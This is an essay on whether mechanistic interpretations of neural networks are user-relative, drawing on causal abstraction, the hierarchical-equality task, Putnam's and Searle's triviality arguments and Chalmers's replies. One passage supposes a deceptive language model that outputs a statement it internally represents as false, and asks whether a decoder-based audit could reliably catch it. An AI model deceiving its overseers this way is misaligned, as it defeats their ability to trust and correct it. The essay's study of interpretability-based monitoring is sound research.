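# Whether mechanistic interpretations of neural networks are user-relative or uniquely determined

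## What an interpretation of a neural network claims

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by describing the computation inside it. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people design the procedure by which a network learns but do not specify what it learns. Researchers therefore work backwards from the trained network. They usually conclude either that certain numbers inside the network represent a certain concept or that the network runs a certain algorithm.

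Such findings raise the question of whether a system's physical states determine what it computes. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued, in 1988 and 1992, that almost any physical system computes almost anything if we can match its physical states to symbols however we like. If something similar holds for neural networks, we learn less about a network from an interpretation than we seem to. Whether it holds depends a good deal on what an interpretation claims.

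### Numbers, and what an interpretation adds to them

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes the numbers produced by the previous layer, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and, in most networks, passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The result is the unit's activation. The activations of a whole layer form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The weights are set during training and then stay fixed, so only the activations change from one input to the next.

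Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a network small enough to follow by hand. It takes four numbers, $x_1$ to $x_4$, which can all be 0 or 1 for present purposes. The four units of its first layer compute $x_1 - x_2$, $x_2 - x_1$, $x_3 - x_4$ and $x_4 - x_3$, with ReLU removing the negative results. Write $a$ for the size of the difference between $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $b$ for the size of the difference between $x_3$ and $x_4$. The second layer then holds the excess of $a$ over $b$, the excess of $b$ over $a$, and $a$ and $b$ themselves. A single output unit combines these into

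$$\text{output} = \max(0,\ |a-b| - 0.99\,(a+b)).$$

The minus sign is needed because with a plus the network would be wrong whenever $a$ and $b$ are both 1. On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first layer's vector is (1, 0, 0, 0), the second layer's is (1, 0, 1, 0), and the output is 0.01. On (1, 0, 0, 1), the vectors are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and the output is 0.

This describes the network completely, and anyone who repeats the arithmetic gets the same numbers, but it doesn't explain what the arithmetic achieves. An interpretation does. For example, one might claim that the network checks whether the first two inputs match, checks whether the last two match, and then compares the results. The claim also covers where these computations happen. The first two units of the first layer check $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the two units next to them check $x_3$ and $x_4$. Only a mapping connects the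 computation to its location. A mapping is a rule that assigns a value of one of the algorithm's variables to each pattern of activations. Here the rule gives "same" when the two units have equal activations and "different" when they do not, so (0, 0) becomes "same" and (1, 0) becomes "different". An output of 0 counts as "yes" and anything above it as "no".

The claim that the units "represent sameness" depends on the mapping, as does every claim of this kind, though people tend to leave the mapping out in ordinary talk. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) say explicitly in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* that whether a network implements an algorithm is always relative to an alignment. An alignment names a set of units for each variable and a function from those units' activations to the variable's values.

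Many interpretations concern a single concept rather than a complete algorithm. The mapping is then often a decoder, or probe, a separate model that researchers train to predict the concept from the network's activations. A feature here means the property of the input that the network supposedly encodes. Researchers also use the word for the internal direction or unit that encodes the property, a confusion that *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) discusses. A circuit belongs to the "where" and is a subset of units and connections that supposedly produces a given behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers can start from a network's parts and look for their roles, or start from a concept and look for parts that fit it. The finished claim needs a mapping in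 both cases.

### One task and three algorithms

The running example is hierarchical equality, a task from psychology. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to answer yes if both pairs contain matching objects or if neither does, and no otherwise. The answer is yes for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but no for (A, B, C, C). David Premack introduced a well-known version of the task in 1983. Psychologists have used it to test for abstract thought because it requires recognizing a relation between relations. As Geiger, Harding and Icard recount, humans and chimpanzees have solved it, but pigeons so far have not. The small network above also solves it for objects that are either 0 or 1.

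In the versions for larger networks, each object is a list of numbers. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses four numbers per object, each between −0.5 and 0.5, so the network receives sixteen numbers in total. The paper compares three algorithms from Geiger, Wu and colleagues. In the table, square brackets stand for the truth value of the equation inside them.

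| Algorithm | Intermediate variables | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | $p = [x_1 = x_2]$ and $q = [x_3 = x_4]$ | $[p = q]$ |
| Left equality | $p = [x_1 = x_2]$ | $[p = [x_3 = x_4]]$ |
| First object | $c = x_1$ | $[[c = x_2] = [x_3 = x_4]]$ |

The both-equalities algorithm is the one that most people would think of. An earlier study of neural networks, *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020), simply describes the task as three equality computations, two on the objects and one on the results. The first-object algorithm looks perverse by comparison, since it does nothing at first except copy an object and leaves all the work for the end. It is still a perfectly good solution. Substitute the intermediate variables into the last step and every row of the table turns into

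$$[\,[x_1 = x_2] = [x_3 = x_4]\,].$$

So the three algorithms give the same output for every input. Observing only a network's inputs and outputs therefore can't show which of them it runs, if any.

The two algorithms can give different answers when researchers change an intermediate value, which they call an intervention. For example, a researcher can run each algorithm on (A, A, B, B) but set its intermediate variable to the value it would have on (C, C, D, D). In the left-equality algorithm, "same" replaces "same", so the answer stays "yes". In the first-object algorithm, C replaces A and doesn't match the second object, so the answer changes to "no". The corresponding swap in a network is called an interchange intervention.

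Geiger and colleagues did this on a trained network with sixteen units in each layer, and counted how often the network's output after a swap agreed with the algorithm's. In the first layer, the best score was 1.00 for both equalities, 0.90 for left equality and 0.52 for first object, where guessing would give about 0.50. These scores came from a mapping that could rotate the layer's vector, so that each variable had its own directions in the space of activations. When each variable had to be assigned its own whole units, the best score for both equalities was 0.73. The results therefore depended on which mappings they allowed. Allowing all mappings does not solve this problem, because Sutter and colleagues prove that with no limit on the mapping, and under a few assumptions about the network, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it.

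### Four ways to end up with more than one interpretation

Two researchers' interpretations of the same network can differ in several ways, most of which are compatible with there being a right answer.

Two researchers whose interpretations seem to conflict may only have chosen different names. One writes 1 for "same" and 0 for "different", the other does the reverse, and each supplies a key. Their tables contradict each other in every row if read without the keys. But the researchers do not disagree about the network, because the keys translate each row of one table into a row of the other without loss, much as 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature.

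The two interpretations may also differ only in detail. A network that matches the both-equalities algorithm perfectly must also match the left-equality algorithm, since one can ignore the variable for the second pair. Geiger and colleagues got only 0.90 for left equality in a layer where both equalities scored 1.00, presumably because their search for the mapping was imperfect. Programmers often describe the same program at different levels of detail. In an example from Geiger, Harding and Icard, a running program can be correctly described as stochastic gradient descent, as the variant of it called Adam, or as Adam with a certain learning rate. The two interpretations conflict only if the researcher who reports left equality means to *deny* that the network has a separate step for the second pair, rather than just leaving that step out of the description. Reports of results do not always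 make clear which is intended.

Interpretations can also differ because the researchers answered different questions. One researcher might ask where the small network establishes that $x_1$ and $x_2$ match, and the answer is in the first two units of its first layer. Another might ask which single unit to hold at zero to force a "yes" on any input, and the answer is the output unit. These answers don't conflict. Williams and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from cases like this. They reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition into parts, and propose to judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention in different research contexts. They may be right, but the fact that researchers ask different questions isn't enough to show it. A road map and a geological map of the same county differ because their makers had different purposes,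 and each can still be wrong about its own subject.

Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), call two explanations incompatible if they share an explanatory goal and a strategy of simplification but posit different computations. The shared goal excludes explanations that differ because they answer different questions, and the shared strategy excludes those that differ only in detail. They also count two explanations as conflicting if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. That seems more debatable, because a network could run the same algorithm in both places.

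Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a device that illustrates such a conflict. It solves hierarchical equality with two intermediate variables. The first, $d_1$, records whether the first pair match. The second, $d_2$, holds the final answer, which the device computes directly from all four inputs and copies to the output. No component is dedicated to checking the second pair, but the result of that check can always be recovered, because the second pair match exactly when $d_1$ and $d_2$ agree. On (A, A, B, C), for instance, $d_1$ is "yes" and $d_2$ is "no", and B and C differ. If the mapping includes this rule and we allow some rather elaborate interventions (changing the verdict on the first pair now means replacing the mechanisms behind both $d_1$ and $d_2$), the device counts as running the both-equalities algorithm. The two interpretations therefore disagree about whether the device checks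 the second pair and compares the two verdicts. Both have two intermediate variables and both are meant to explain how the device gets its answer, so if that question has a definite answer, at least one of them is wrong.

This does threaten the idea of a correct interpretation if both candidates pass every test we accept. An interpretation is called identifiable if the stated evidence and assumptions fix it uniquely, up to differences declared irrelevant beforehand. The problem also arises in trained networks. Méloux and colleagues found incompatible explanations of small trained networks, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports alternative explanations in pre-trained language models.

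But it does not follow that the answer depends on who gives it. An interpretation is user-relative if it is true only relative to a choice that the interpreter makes, and no fact about the system makes that choice correct. For the device just described, a fact does bear on the choice. Changing $d_1$ alone leaves the output as it was, whereas changing one check in a device that has a separate check for each pair flips the output. Two readers who had only inputs and outputs could not settle their disagreement, but this experiment would give them the evidence they lacked.

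If instead no experiment could ever separate the two interpretations, the facts about the network may not determine which is correct, but this would hold for every user. User-relativity also requires that the reader choose the mapping and that the truth of the claim depend on that choice. Somebody who accepts this can reply that the experiment on $d_1$ settles the matter only for those who agree that one should change the device's own variables one at a time, and can ask what makes that the right test. Geiger, Harding and Icard are themselves inclined to accept the elaborate mapping as a genuine implementation, and they attribute the contrary intuition to our ideas about what makes a *good* explanation.

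### What hangs on the answer

Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition among the field's goals, and Barez and colleagues consider safety measures based only on behaviour too weak against deceptive models. Suppose a language model outputs the statement that a chemical is harmless, and an auditor using a decoder reports that the model represents this statement as false. If the report describes the model, it is evidence of something like lying and gives the developer a reason to withhold the model. But if it describes the decoder, an auditor with a different decoder might report the opposite about the same activations, and it is hard to see why anyone should act on either report.

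The auditor could go wrong in more than one way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well, from a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim. In its example of a mismatch, which is close to the auditor's case, researchers find that a linear decoder can read off a concept and report this as evidence that the network computes the concept. The device with $d_1$ and $d_2$ shows how that can mislead. A decoder that compares the two variables will be right about the second pair every time, even though no part of the device compares them. A better measurement might fix this error, but it would not decide between two incompatible interpretations that both pass it.

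Explanations that a company has to file with a regulator have a similar problem. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) starts from the premise that explanations are not unique, varies seven choices that an analyst has to make, and traces their effects on a regulatory statement. It concludes that the evidence from circuits is not robust to changes that a careful analyst could defend. A regulator who sees only the filed statement cannot tell which other statements the same network would have supported.

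## Putnam's and Searle's arguments and the replies to them

The problem of one system having many computational descriptions first came up in the philosophy of mind. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that a brain has a mind because it carries out the right computation, and that anything else carrying out the same computation would have a mind too. This view needs an account of implementation, the relation between a physical system and the computation it carries out. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* (Schweizer 2019) describes the most straightforward one, known as the simple mapping account. On this account, a system implements a computation if some mapping from its physical states to the computation's states makes the physical changes match the computational ones.

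In a discussion in the 1970s, which William Lycan reported in 1981, Ian Hinckfuss asked his audience to consider a pail of water standing in the sun. So much goes on among the water molecules that, if we group their states suitably, the pail might have the same organization as a human mind. Geiger and colleagues, citing Mark Sprevak's 2018 survey of the field, treat this example as the forerunner of Putnam's proof and Searle's argument.

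### Putnam's theorem

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam claimed that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. An open system is one that its surroundings affect, so nearly any object qualifies. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state. The automata in the main theorem have no inputs or outputs. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, quotes and reconstructs the proof, which needs three premises:

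Premise 1: An ordinary open system is never in exactly the same total physical state at two different times.

The second premise is that a system implements an automaton during a period if its physical states can be mapped to the automaton's states so that, throughout that period, each physical state causes the system to enter one that maps to the automaton's next state.

Premise 3: Any collection of total states, however miscellaneous, counts as a physical state that the mapping can use.

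Conclusion: Every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton without inputs or outputs, over any period we choose.

Putnam supports premise 1 by pointing out that electromagnetic and gravitational radiation from natural clocks reaches every such system, so the system is never in exactly the same state at two different times. He does not list premise 3 separately, but his construction depends on it.

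His example covers the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Let the system be a rock. Let $s_1$ be the set of all total states that the rock passes through from 12:00 up to 12:01, $s_2$ the set for the next minute, and so on up to $s_7$. By premise 1, no total state belongs to two of these sets. Now define

$$a = s_1 \lor s_3 \lor s_5 \lor s_7, \qquad b = s_2 \lor s_4 \lor s_6.$$

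The rock is in $a$ whenever its total state belongs to one of the odd-numbered sets, and in $b$ whenever it belongs to an even-numbered one. If we map $a$ to A and $b$ to B, the rock runs the automaton. A different grouping makes it run a different automaton in the same seven minutes. For example, if we map $s_1$, $s_4$ and $s_7$ to A, $s_2$ and $s_5$ to B, and $s_3$ and $s_6$ to C, the rock cycles through three states.

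| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $s_4$ | $s_5$ | $s_6$ | $s_7$ |
| Two-state automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Three-state automaton | A | B | C | A | B | C | A |

Premise 1 matters because if the rock returned during the second minute to a total state from the first, that state would have to count as both A and B. Chalmers points out that the meaning of "A" does not change from minute to minute. Putnam uses the time only to pick out the sets. Each set is a fixed collection of physical states, so the rock would be in $a$ if it entered one of the states in $a$ on some other day.

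Putnam knew that a rock cannot implement an automaton with inputs and outputs, because we cannot call anything we like an input or an output. He made a weaker claim about these automata, that a system implements every automaton with the same dependence of outputs on inputs. Chalmers illustrates this with two machines that output zero whatever number they receive. The first does nothing else, while the second checks whether the number is prime before outputting zero. If Putnam is right, the first machine also tests for primes. By the same reasoning, a network that solves hierarchical equality runs the both-equalities, left-equality and first-object algorithms at once, because all three give the right answers. Putnam concluded that functionalism, the view that having a mind is a matter of internal organization, would reduce to behaviourism.

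The claim that every system implements every computation would also cause problems outside the philosophy of mind. Curtis-Trudel's *Computation in Context* gives the example of a laptop whose sorting time grows with the square of the length of the list. We would normally explain this by saying that the laptop uses selection sort, and that it would have been faster with mergesort. But if the laptop implements every computation, it already implements mergesort, and the explanation fails. We also couldn't predict a robot's path through an obstacle course from its path-finding algorithm, because it would also be running algorithms that lead elsewhere.

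### Searle's wall

In a 1990 address, Searle claimed that the molecules in his wall could be interpreted as running the word processor WordStar, and he returned to the argument in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). Schweizer notes that Searle simply asserted the claim about the wall. In 1996, Jack Copeland proved what he called "Searle's Theorem" and observed that it is essentially an objection Max Newman had raised against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Newman argued that if we know only that *some* relation with a given structure holds among a set of things, we know little more than how many things there are, because we can always define such a relation if there are enough things.

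Curtis-Trudel uses the same device in his version of the triviality argument. He pairs each state of the program with a group of states of the wall, then defines a relation under which one group leads to another exactly when the first group's program state leads to the other's. Under this relation, the groups have the structure of the program. However, this guarantees less than Putnam's construction does, because the wall may never pass from one group to the next in that order. Putnam's rock does pass through its groups in the right order, at least for seven minutes, because he defined them by what the rock did.

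Searle cared more about a different claim, that computation isn't intrinsic to a physical system and an observer has to assign it. He argued that physics describes a wall or a chip in terms of properties such as mass and charge, and nothing in that description makes a state a symbol. Symbols and the rules for manipulating them, which Searle calls syntax, exist only when someone treats the states that way.

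Searle's claim that syntax depends on an observer is independent of Putnam's conclusion. Putnam's definition requires only that a mapping exist, and a mapping can exist without anyone having thought of it. If his theorem is correct, rocks were implementing every automaton long before there were any observers. Those computations would be objective, even though there would be far too many of them. Conversely, computation could require an observer even if only one description fitted a system. A crack in a cliff may be shaped like the letter S and no other letter, but it is not a letter until somebody reads it as one. Searle allowed in 1990 that under a tighter definition of computation his wall might not run every program, but he thought syntax would still depend on an observer.

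Chalmers replies that once we have said what implementation requires, it is a matter of fact whether the wall meets the requirements, and it almost certainly does not. He grants that computational descriptions are relative to observers in the weak sense that we choose which one to mention. Most systems implement more than one automaton, and every system implements the trivial one-state automaton. But choosing a description doesn't make it true. This seems a good answer to anyone who infers that computation is subjective because several descriptions fit. It is a less complete answer to Searle, who could ask what in the physics makes Chalmers's requirements the right ones.

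### What the system would have done otherwise

Little of the criticism concerns Premise 1. Chalmers accepts it, and says the theorem would still be strong even if some systems did repeat themselves, as long as it held for all the others.

Premise 2 is a more promising target, because it accepts a mapping based only on what a system happens to do between 12:00 and 12:07. Copeland and Chalmers both proposed in 1996 that the mapping must also correctly describe what the system would have done in other circumstances. Chalmers finds that Putnam's construction fails this requirement in two ways.

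One objection concerns the transitions that the rock actually makes. The rock passed from $a$ to $b$ at 12:01, but if a cloud had covered the sun at that moment, it might have entered a total state that belongs to neither. Putnam had argued that a being with unlimited mathematical ability could deduce the move to $b$ from the earlier state, and that $a$ therefore really does cause $b$. But he also lets this being know everything that acts on the rock during the following minute. Chalmers objects that this information is illegitimate, because the present state and the laws of nature must together determine the next state, and they don't when an object is exposed to outside influences.

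Putnam's construction also leaves out states that the automaton doesn't enter during the run. Suppose the automaton also has states C, D and E, with C leading to D and D to E. During its seven minutes of A and B, the rock does nothing that could correspond to C, so the mapping gives C no physical counterpart. We could map C to some states that the rock never enters, but there's no reason to think these would lead to anything we mapped to D. The rock reproduces what computer scientists call a trace, the list of states in a single run, whereas an automaton consists of all its rules, including those that a particular run never uses.

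Putnam anticipated an objection about counterfactuals and dismissed it. On David Lewis's analysis, the truth of a counterfactual depends on the similarity between possible worlds, a notion Putnam considered hopelessly vague. But Chalmers doesn't need a measure of similarity. He requires that the system go from $a$ to $b$ in all or nearly all circumstances, however it came to be in $a$, much as we require a law of gravity to hold generally.

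Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, gives up Putnam's conclusion and defends a weaker one, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a program. How much this weakening matters depends on what we want from the notion of computation. In the case of consciousness, the idea that only what actually happens should count has some appeal. Chalmers mentions an argument for it by Tim Maudlin. If we disconnect a part of a machine that stays idle throughout a run, some counterfactuals about the machine become false, but it would be odd if its experience vanished as a result. A trace is clearly not enough for someone who wants to explain a neural network, though, because they also want to know what the network will do with the next input.

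### A clock, a dial and a notebook

Chalmers shows that a rock may satisfy even his stricter version of premise 2. Suppose the rock contains a clock, meaning a part that reliably goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it. Suppose it also contains a dial, meaning a part that can be in any of several positions and stays in that position. He suggests that patterns of radioactive decay might provide a clock, and marks on the rock a dial. Let $[i, j]$ be the state in which the clock has reached its $i$-th state and the dial is in position $j$.

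Consider an automaton in which A leads to B, B leads to A, and C leads to A. The dial is in position 1, and the mapping assigns $[1,1]$ to A, $[2,1]$ to B, $[3,1]$ to A, and so on. This sequence never reaches C, so the mapping also uses dial position 2, assigning $[1,2]$ to C, $[2,2]$ to A, $[3,2]$ to B, and so on. Each rule of the automaton now holds counterfactually too. If the dial had started in position 2, the rock would have been in C and then gone to A, regardless of the weather. The same method works for any automaton without inputs, provided that the clock never runs out of states.

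Chalmers concludes from this that automata without inputs are unsuited to describing a mind. Each of their states has exactly one successor, so they can only follow a single sequence of states that eventually repeats. With inputs, a state can have several successors, and the clock and the dial are no longer enough, because they behave the same way whatever the input is.

But a small addition brings the problem back. We can give the system a memory that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, such as a notebook in which it writes down each input. From the notebook's state we can work out which inputs the system has received, and from those inputs we can work out which state any given automaton would now be in, so we can map the system's states to the automaton's. If we also add a dial to cover any states that the automaton never reaches from its starting point, the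 system implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour, and all the counterfactuals hold. So the idle machine that always outputs zero does test for primes once it has a notebook and a dial.

Chalmers considers ruling out the notebook as irrelevant to what the machine does, because no part of the machine ever reads it, but he isn't sure this would work. A machine that really tests for primes and then outputs zero regardless also performs calculations that make no difference to its output. He calls the result for these automata counterintuitive but accepts it.

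His solution is the *combinatorial state automaton*, whose state is a list of components, each with its own value, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape. The rules give the next value of each component, which may depend on the present values of all the others. A system implements such an automaton only if it has a separate physical region for each component and the rules hold for every combination of values.

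Giving each part of a system its own notebook is not enough to meet Chalmers's conditions. Suppose a system has three such parts, so that the input $I$ turns the state $[a, b, c]$ into $[aI, bI, cI]$. The first part depends only on its own past and the input, but the first component of the automaton will usually depend on the other components too. If we change $b$, the first part behaves as before and the mapping gives the wrong result. To avoid this, each part would have to record the state of all three, so that $[a, b, c]$ turned into $[abcI, abcI, abcI]$. Such a system does meet Chalmers's conditions for any three-component automaton with its input-output behaviour. But it triples in size at every step, and after 100 steps it is about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times its original size.

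No real object will satisfy the definition in this way. Chalmers still counts the expanding system as a false implementation that his definition should exclude. He suggests requiring that a uniform mechanism underlie each transition, but leaves others to work out exactly what that means.

He is not entirely satisfied with the requirement of separate regions either. A computer with virtual memory stores a variable wherever there is free space, so the variable has no region of its own, although the computer surely implements the program. But he also shows that without some requirement of this kind, automata with components are no harder to implement than automata without them. Suppose a system has four overall states, $S_1$ to $S_4$, and no parts. We can invent two components for it, $p$ and $q$. Component $p$ is "yes" in $S_1$ and $S_2$ and "no" in $S_3$ and $S_4$, while $q$ is "yes" in $S_1$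 and $S_3$ and "no" in $S_2$ and $S_4$. All four combinations of $p$ and $q$ occur, and any rules about $p$ and $q$ are just rules about the four states in a different notation. The system therefore meets the conditions for an automaton with two interacting components, though the components exist only in the way we have grouped its states.

### Which states we may group together

Many people first object to Putnam that "$s_1$ or $s_3$ or $s_5$ or $s_7$" isn't a genuine state of the rock, which amounts to denying premise 3. Chalmers does not pursue this objection because he doubts that there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

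Peter Godfrey-Smith writes in *Online Papers* that his 2009 article discusses and extends arguments that the functional descriptions in mainstream functionalism either apply trivially to any complex system or only describe behaviour. He distinguishes a system's control system from its transducers, the outer layer through which it receives inputs and produces outputs. People can have very unusual interfaces with the world and still have minds. If a functionalist therefore decides that specific inputs and outputs don't matter, Hinckfuss's pail can no longer be dismissed for having the wrong ones. Only the mapping of internal states is left, and Hinckfuss's argument becomes more threatening.

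Godfrey-Smith also doubts that the appeal to components is as powerful as it looks. Several different physical states may count as the same value of a component. If the parts of a system are to vary independently, as Chalmers requires, it seems that each of these states must produce the right result in combination with every physical state that counts as a given value of another component. Godfrey-Smith considers this too strict for living things. A brain changes as it ages, and nobody expects it to work properly with one part in a state typical of infancy and the rest in states typical of old age.

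If we relax the requirement, more depends on premise 3, and we need to limit which physical states a mapping may group together. Godfrey-Smith thinks that functionalists can resist triviality this way, but that doing so weakens their usual claim that a functional description is autonomous, meaning that it doesn't matter what a system consists of as long as its states play the right roles. If the physical character of the states helps decide which of them we may group together, then what the system consists of does matter to some extent. Schiller, in *The Swapping Constraint*, proposes another limit, meant to help specify when two physical states non-trivially implement the same computational state.

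Another reply is to leave implementation undefined. *Computational Implementation* (2016) treats it as a primitive concept, on the grounds that most interesting concepts, such as cause and person, resist analysis into necessary and sufficient conditions. This blocks Putnam's theorem, which needs a sufficient condition for implementation. It is less clear how a primitive concept would help two researchers who disagree about which of two algorithms a network implements.

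### Accepting that the pail computes

Schweizer accepts the simple mapping account, along with the result that pails of water implement whatever computation our brains do. What he rejects is a further premise that people need in order to turn this into an objection to the computational theory of mind:

Premise 4: Any physical system that implements the right computation thereby has a mind.

Adding premise 4 implies that the pail has a mind, which is absurd. Most defenders of the computational theory therefore look for a stricter account of implementation. Schweizer thinks they are giving up the wrong premise. Geologists have no simple sufficient condition for an arrangement of matter to be a tectonic plate, and he sees no reason to expect one for minds. He thinks being a cognitive system is a matter of degree and depends on a broad range of capacities, such as using language, making plans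 and learning from past encounters with objects. In his view, a computational theory should start from these capacities and try to explain them, and the pail has none to explain. He also points out that nobody considers the simple mapping account a threat to electrical engineering.

This is a reasonable defence of a science of the mind, but it doesn't help much in choosing between algorithms. Schweizer can set the pail aside because nothing it does needs a computational explanation. The behaviour of a network trained on hierarchical equality does need one, and the both-equalities and first-object algorithms would each account for its answers. Schweizer proposes that a computational account of the mind should specify the state transitions that lead from inputs to outputs. So he too needs a way to choose between rival specifications, and an account of implementation that admits all of them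 doesn't provide one. Curtis-Trudel, who also declines to add a general restriction on mappings, relies on context to settle which way of describing a system is at issue.

### The premises applied to a trained network

A neural network differs from a rock in ways that affect each of Putnam's premises. Premise 4 is hardly relevant, though, because someone who claims that a network compares two pairs of objects is not claiming that it has a mind.

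Premise 1 fails in its original form. With fixed weights and no added randomness, the same input always produces the same activations, so the passage of time doesn't supply new states, but different inputs may. If a layer's activations are different for every input, the layer can serve as the notebook in Chalmers's construction, because we can work out the input from the activations, and then the value that any variable of any algorithm should have for that input.

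Some layers preserve less. In the small hand-built network that Geiger and colleagues use as an illustration, the first layer produces the vector (0, 0, 0, 0) for both the input (0, 0, 0, 0) and the input (1, 1, 0, 0). The first object is 0 in the first input and 1 in the second. A mapping has to assign the same value to the same activations, so no mapping can recover the first object's value from that layer. A mapping could still recover it from the input itself, but that would not show how the network processes it.

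Premise 2 becomes much harder to satisfy, since we can check directly what a network would have done in other circumstances. Geiger and colleagues observe that only computing resources limit our access to these systems. Researchers can supply any input, set any unit to any value, and repeat the run under identical conditions without outside interference. A mapping that fits only one run is likely to fail on the next input. The task also determines what counts as an input and an output, at least in cases like hierarchical equality.

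Interchange interventions impose something like the strict condition that Godfrey-Smith found excessive, since they mix values from two inputs. His example of the ageing brain is a weaker objection here, because the weights don't change between the two runs. These interventions can also distinguish algorithms with identical input-output behaviour, as they did with the both-equalities and first-object algorithms when the mapping could only rotate the layer.

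So for networks we can reject both Putnam's original theorem, which requires only that the mapping fit the states a system actually goes through, and the version with a clock and a dial, which works only for automata that ignore their inputs. Searle's wall example gives us no reason to think that an image classifier is running WordStar. That leaves premise 3 and the argument about systems that have the right input-output behaviour and keep enough information about their inputs.

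Premise 3 still holds because the inputs, the outputs and the causal graph do not by themselves determine which sets of activation vectors we may treat as a single value of a variable. Chalmers's requirement of separate regions would greatly narrow the options if it meant that each variable needs its own units. But as Geiger and colleagues point out, in trained networks the same units tend to help encode several things at once, which is why the both-equalities algorithm matched the trained network only after a rotation. Requiring separate units would mean discarding an interpretation that passed every other test.

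Once we allow rotations, however, we need a reason to exclude more complicated transformations. If we allow every transformation, the value of each variable can depend in any way on the activations of the whole layer, and we can invent components as we did for the system with four states. Geiger and colleagues' definition of implementation leaves open which transformations are permitted. They read the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, which covers the case where every transformation is permitted, as an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones.

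Searle's claim about observers has not been refuted either, although the network's causal structure limits what it could apply to. An observer cannot choose what happens when we change an activation. Observers would also have no choice of mapping if facts about the network determined which mappings are legitimate. If those facts don't determine this, a researcher who permits only rotations has made a choice and has to justify it.

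## What causal structure leaves open about labels and meanings

Suppose two researchers agree on every causal fact about a network, including its weights, its activations for every input, and how changing any activation would affect the output. They could still disagree about which activation means "true" and which means "false", or about what a unit's activation represents. Some philosophers conclude that a system's causal structure doesn't settle what it computes. Their standard example is a single electronic gate.

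### A gate that computes both AND and OR

*The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a gate with two inputs and one output, whose voltages are each either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts). The output is high only if both inputs are high. To say what the gate computes, we have to decide which voltage stands for 1 (true) and which for 0 (false).

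| Voltages | High is 1, low is 0 | High is 0, low is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| low, low → low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high → low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low → low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high → high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high is 1, we get the truth table of AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. If high is 0, we get the truth table of OR, which gives 1 unless both inputs are 0. Further experiments on the gate wouldn't help, because the left-hand column already lists its response to every combination of inputs. Fresco and colleagues conclude that it is indeterminate which of the two functions the gate computes.

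A unit in a neural network can behave in the same way. Take a unit whose two inputs are each 0 or 1, give both a weight of 1, and let the unit subtract 1 from the sum before applying ReLU. Its activation is

$$\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The unit computes AND if 1 means true, and OR if 0 means true. It may seem natural to treat 0 as false, since a unit with an activation of 0 passes nothing on to the next layer. But the small hand-built network for hierarchical equality has an output of 0 when the answer is "yes", and its units for the first pair are both at 0 when the objects match. If we read 0 as true throughout, its last step checks whether two verdicts are equal. If we read positive numbers as true, the same step computes exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of the two pairs differs.

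Logicians call two functions duals if swapping 0 and 1 everywhere turns one into the other, as with AND and OR. The problem doesn't arise for the few functions that are their own duals, such as negation, where "0 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 0" remains the same rule after the swap. Such functions become rarer as the number of inputs grows. By Fresco and colleagues' formula, they make up 4 of the 16 functions of two inputs, but only one in 65,536 of the functions of five inputs.

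The problem also arises for functions of numbers other than 0 and 1. Consider a device that adds two voltages, so that inputs of 2 and 3 produce 5. If we read each number as a logarithm to base 10, the inputs stand for 100 and 1,000, the output stands for 100,000, and the device multiplies. Fresco and colleagues see no reason to prefer either description if we consider the device by itself. They recommend looking at what surrounds it, and cite research by Gabbiani and colleagues on a locust neuron that responds to approaching objects. The surroundings of an operation in a neural network can also favor one description. Many classifiers exponentiate their final outputs to turn them into probabilities, so adding to one of these outputs multiplies its exponential. That seems a good reason to describe the addition as a multiplication.

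The two readings in the AND/OR example differ only in their labels, as when one researcher writes 1 for "same" and another writes 0, so they don't conflict once each reading's labels are defined. Labels matter more when they carry a meaning of their own. For example, if an auditor uses a decoder to tell whether a language model represents a statement as true or false, swapping the decoder's labels would reverse the result. But the auditor can run the model on statements known to be true or false and see which activations go with each. This ties the labels to something outside the activations, so the swapped labels would be wrong.

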